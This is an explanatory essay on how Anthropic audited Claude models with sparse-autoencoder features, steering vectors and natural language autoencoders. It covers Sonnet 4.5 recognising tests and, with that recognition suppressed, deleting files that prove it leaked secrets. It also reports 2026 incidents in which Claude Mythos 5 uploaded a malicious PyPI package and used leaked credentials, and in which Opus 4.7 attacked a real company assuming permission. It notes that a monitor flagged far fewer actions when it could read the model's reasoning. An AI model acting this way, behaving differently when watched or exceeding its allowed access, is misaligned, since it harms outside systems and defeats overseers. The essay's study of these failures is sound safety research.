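If α is 1 and the word "test" scores 1 in the old model and 3 in the new one, its amplified score is 5. Words that training made more likely therefore become even more likely. The amplified model called scenarios tests more often and earlier in its answers, and it did so for one scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had not called a test. This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 could register a scenario as artificial without writing that it was.

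The team then collected 14 directions in the activations that might represent the idea of being in a test. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were steering vectors made from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The team subtracted each direction from the model's activations while rerunning the 100 scenarios.

All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less. Some also made it misbehave, 8–9% of the time for the most effective direction and between zero and 5% for most of the others. In one scenario, an AI assistant has been leaking company secrets and gets a chance to delete the files that prove it. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused emphatically. With one direction suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

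### How much the 8% shows

The figure represents eight or nine responses to 100 prompts and is the highest of 14, so it probably overstates the typical effect a little. As a control, the team also subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength, and none of them produced a misaligned action in the 100 scenarios. The effect is therefore unlikely to be just the result of a strong disturbance.

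The effect was weaker in other tests. In a test of research sabotage with 50 prompts, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases. In a test involving financial crimes, where Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested, misbehaviour stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot of the model reacted more strongly than the final one, sometimes misbehaving more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for part of the improvement during training, and that the model also became better behaved in ways unrelated to tests.

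A direction labelled "fictional scenario" might also contain something related to ethics, in which case subtracting it would have directly weakened the model's ethical restraint. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but considered it less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The steered model also deleted the files without any of the written deliberation that usually precedes such an act, so the intervention may have damaged its reasoning.

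The team also tested whether the same features matter when nobody intervenes on them. They took 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot and used four features to predict which were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to affect ordinary behaviour somewhat, though these features leave most of the variation unexplained. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* rightly warns against reading the result as proof that the model was secretly misaligned. Even under the strongest intervention, the model behaved at least as well as Sonnet 4.

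In his talk on pragmatic interpretability, Nanda said the team in this audit had succeeded by "incredibly stupid methods", meaning they subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another. He said years of ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this purpose. He is right that the simpler method takes fewer resources, since anyone can write two sentences in a minute, while an SAE takes a great deal of computing.

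The system card reports more favourable results for SAEs. They supplied ten of the 14 directions and showed which concepts had grown during training. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, two directions, one an SAE feature and the other derived from a pair of prompts, stood out for causing several kinds of bad behaviour. The two methods seem to have worked about equally well for suppressing a concept the team could already name, which still favours prompt pairs because they don't require training an SAE.

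### System cards in 2026

Anthropic ended the Sonnet 4.5 investigation by recommending that audits of this kind become standard before a release. It has continued them, for example by using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Claude Opus 4.6. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes what Anthropic calls a wide-ranging alignment assessment. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* points out that this assessment repeats the Sonnet 4.5 design, in which auditors check whether the model recognises a test without saying so, then suppress that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

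The Mythos Preview audit also covered features active during misbehaviour. According to the notes *White-Box Interpretability*, the team trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They then picked out the features that mattered using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the output. The labels on these features include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

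Such labels, though they sound like a confession, have the same weakness as "sights in Paris". A feature that responds to passages about guilt may activate because the model is processing a situation in which a person would feel guilty. The gradients are a partial safeguard because they at least connect the feature to what the model did next.

More fundamentally, auditors can only read activations in the situations they think to test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits didn't warn it of misbehaviour as severe as that of some of its models in the summer of 2026. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

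### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

In the exercises that went wrong, Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The models were told there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

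Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it could reach was simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, largely accepted that the model believed this and treated the attacks as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in a longer assessment. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

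Most of the new evidence came from behavioural experiments. Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only 1% of its steps. The comparison is a little unfair because the copies were asked an explicit question and hadn't read that there was no internet access, but the difference is very large.

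The investigators also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real, and then let the model continue. The added signs raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned that route to the upload only when a line in the output stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of continuations.

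The team then used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, to check Mythos 5's activations for doubts it didn't write down. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in ordinary text.

| Reading | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| T-lens, for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" | Elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
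| NLA, during steps that called the environment simulated | Described it as real in 44 of 234 steps (19%) |
| NLA, during answers that denied any harm | Repeatedly described the answer as a rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 (4%) |

Anthropic considers each result inconclusive and the two together only weakly suggestive. The first is a small difference, and the second is more striking because the team counted only steps where the surrounding text gave no hint that anything was real. But NLAs produce false details, and the word "real" is ambiguous. When Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, an NLA described a real payment page that had loaded. This could mean that the model represented the page as belonging to an actual company, or merely as working. Taking the same reading during an exercise that was actually simulated would help distinguish the two.

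Anthropic itself gives an innocent explanation of the third result. A model writing an argument for carrying on is building a justification in the ordinary sense, so the NLA may simply be describing the text. The team counted a case only if the signal appeared in at least three of five repeated NLA readings. This removes random errors, but not mistakes that the NLA makes every time.

Anthropic also investigated an unreleased research model that had broken into several outside systems. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 responses, but carried on with the task in 210 of those 225. NLAs indicated rationalisation in ten of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal of it in responses where the model admitted the targets were real and stopped. If those were just the 15 remaining responses, this is weak evidence of a difference,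 because a signal that appears in 5% of responses, roughly the rate among the 210, would be missing from all 15 about half the time.

Investigators could explain a third incident without internal readings. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission. When investigators added a notice to the company's system that access was forbidden, the model's rate of engaging with the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Editing the transcript was thus enough to tell the rival explanations apart, much as clarifying the prompt was in DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance.

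### Which evidence the investigators trusted

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about edited transcripts and internal readings, which depend on details of the team's setup.

This ranking seems to conflict with the rest of the assessment. Written reasoning had misled the company in July. It also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The edited transcripts seem to be stronger evidence, because each lets researchers compare the model's behaviour under two conditions that differ in a known way. Anthropic partly agrees, since it trusts such comparisons more than it trusts any single percentage from an AI grader.

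Unlike the other methods, internal readings don't depend on the model describing itself honestly. In these incidents they supported the same conclusion as the behavioural experiments. This agreement made the conclusion somewhat more credible, but Anthropic would have reached it without the readings.

The internal readings also came late in the process. The company found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found a fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Investigators studied only the first three in depth, and the assessment gives internal readings for two of them. Reading a model's activations is not much use until someone knows which few moments matter.

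By contrast, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It describes a study of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and doesn't mention any readings of the models' internals.

### Accounts written by the companies

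Anthropic or its collaborators wrote most of these accounts, including the benchmark, whose authors were mainly from the company and its Fellows program. A company decides which investigations to publish and how to describe them, and it has less reason to write up an audit in which the interpretability tools found nothing. The published cases may therefore make the tools look more useful than they usually are.

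Some of the findings are easier to believe because they went against Anthropic's interests. Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score, and Anthropic published evidence that the score was partly misleading. In September it replaced its explanation of the incidents with a less favorable one. Sheshadri et al. likewise reported that tools their own colleagues had helped develop performed worse than simpler ones.

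Outsiders can check some of these accounts much more thoroughly than others. AuditBench's models, agent and training data are public, so anyone with enough computing power can try a better filter for the SAE or a stronger investigator. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can dispute its interpretation of the model's words, but they can't repeat the NLA readings without access to the model itself.

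METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. It has wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. If METR's investigators could also run the NLAs on Mythos 5, they could take the missing measurement from a real simulation and find out whether 19% is unusual.
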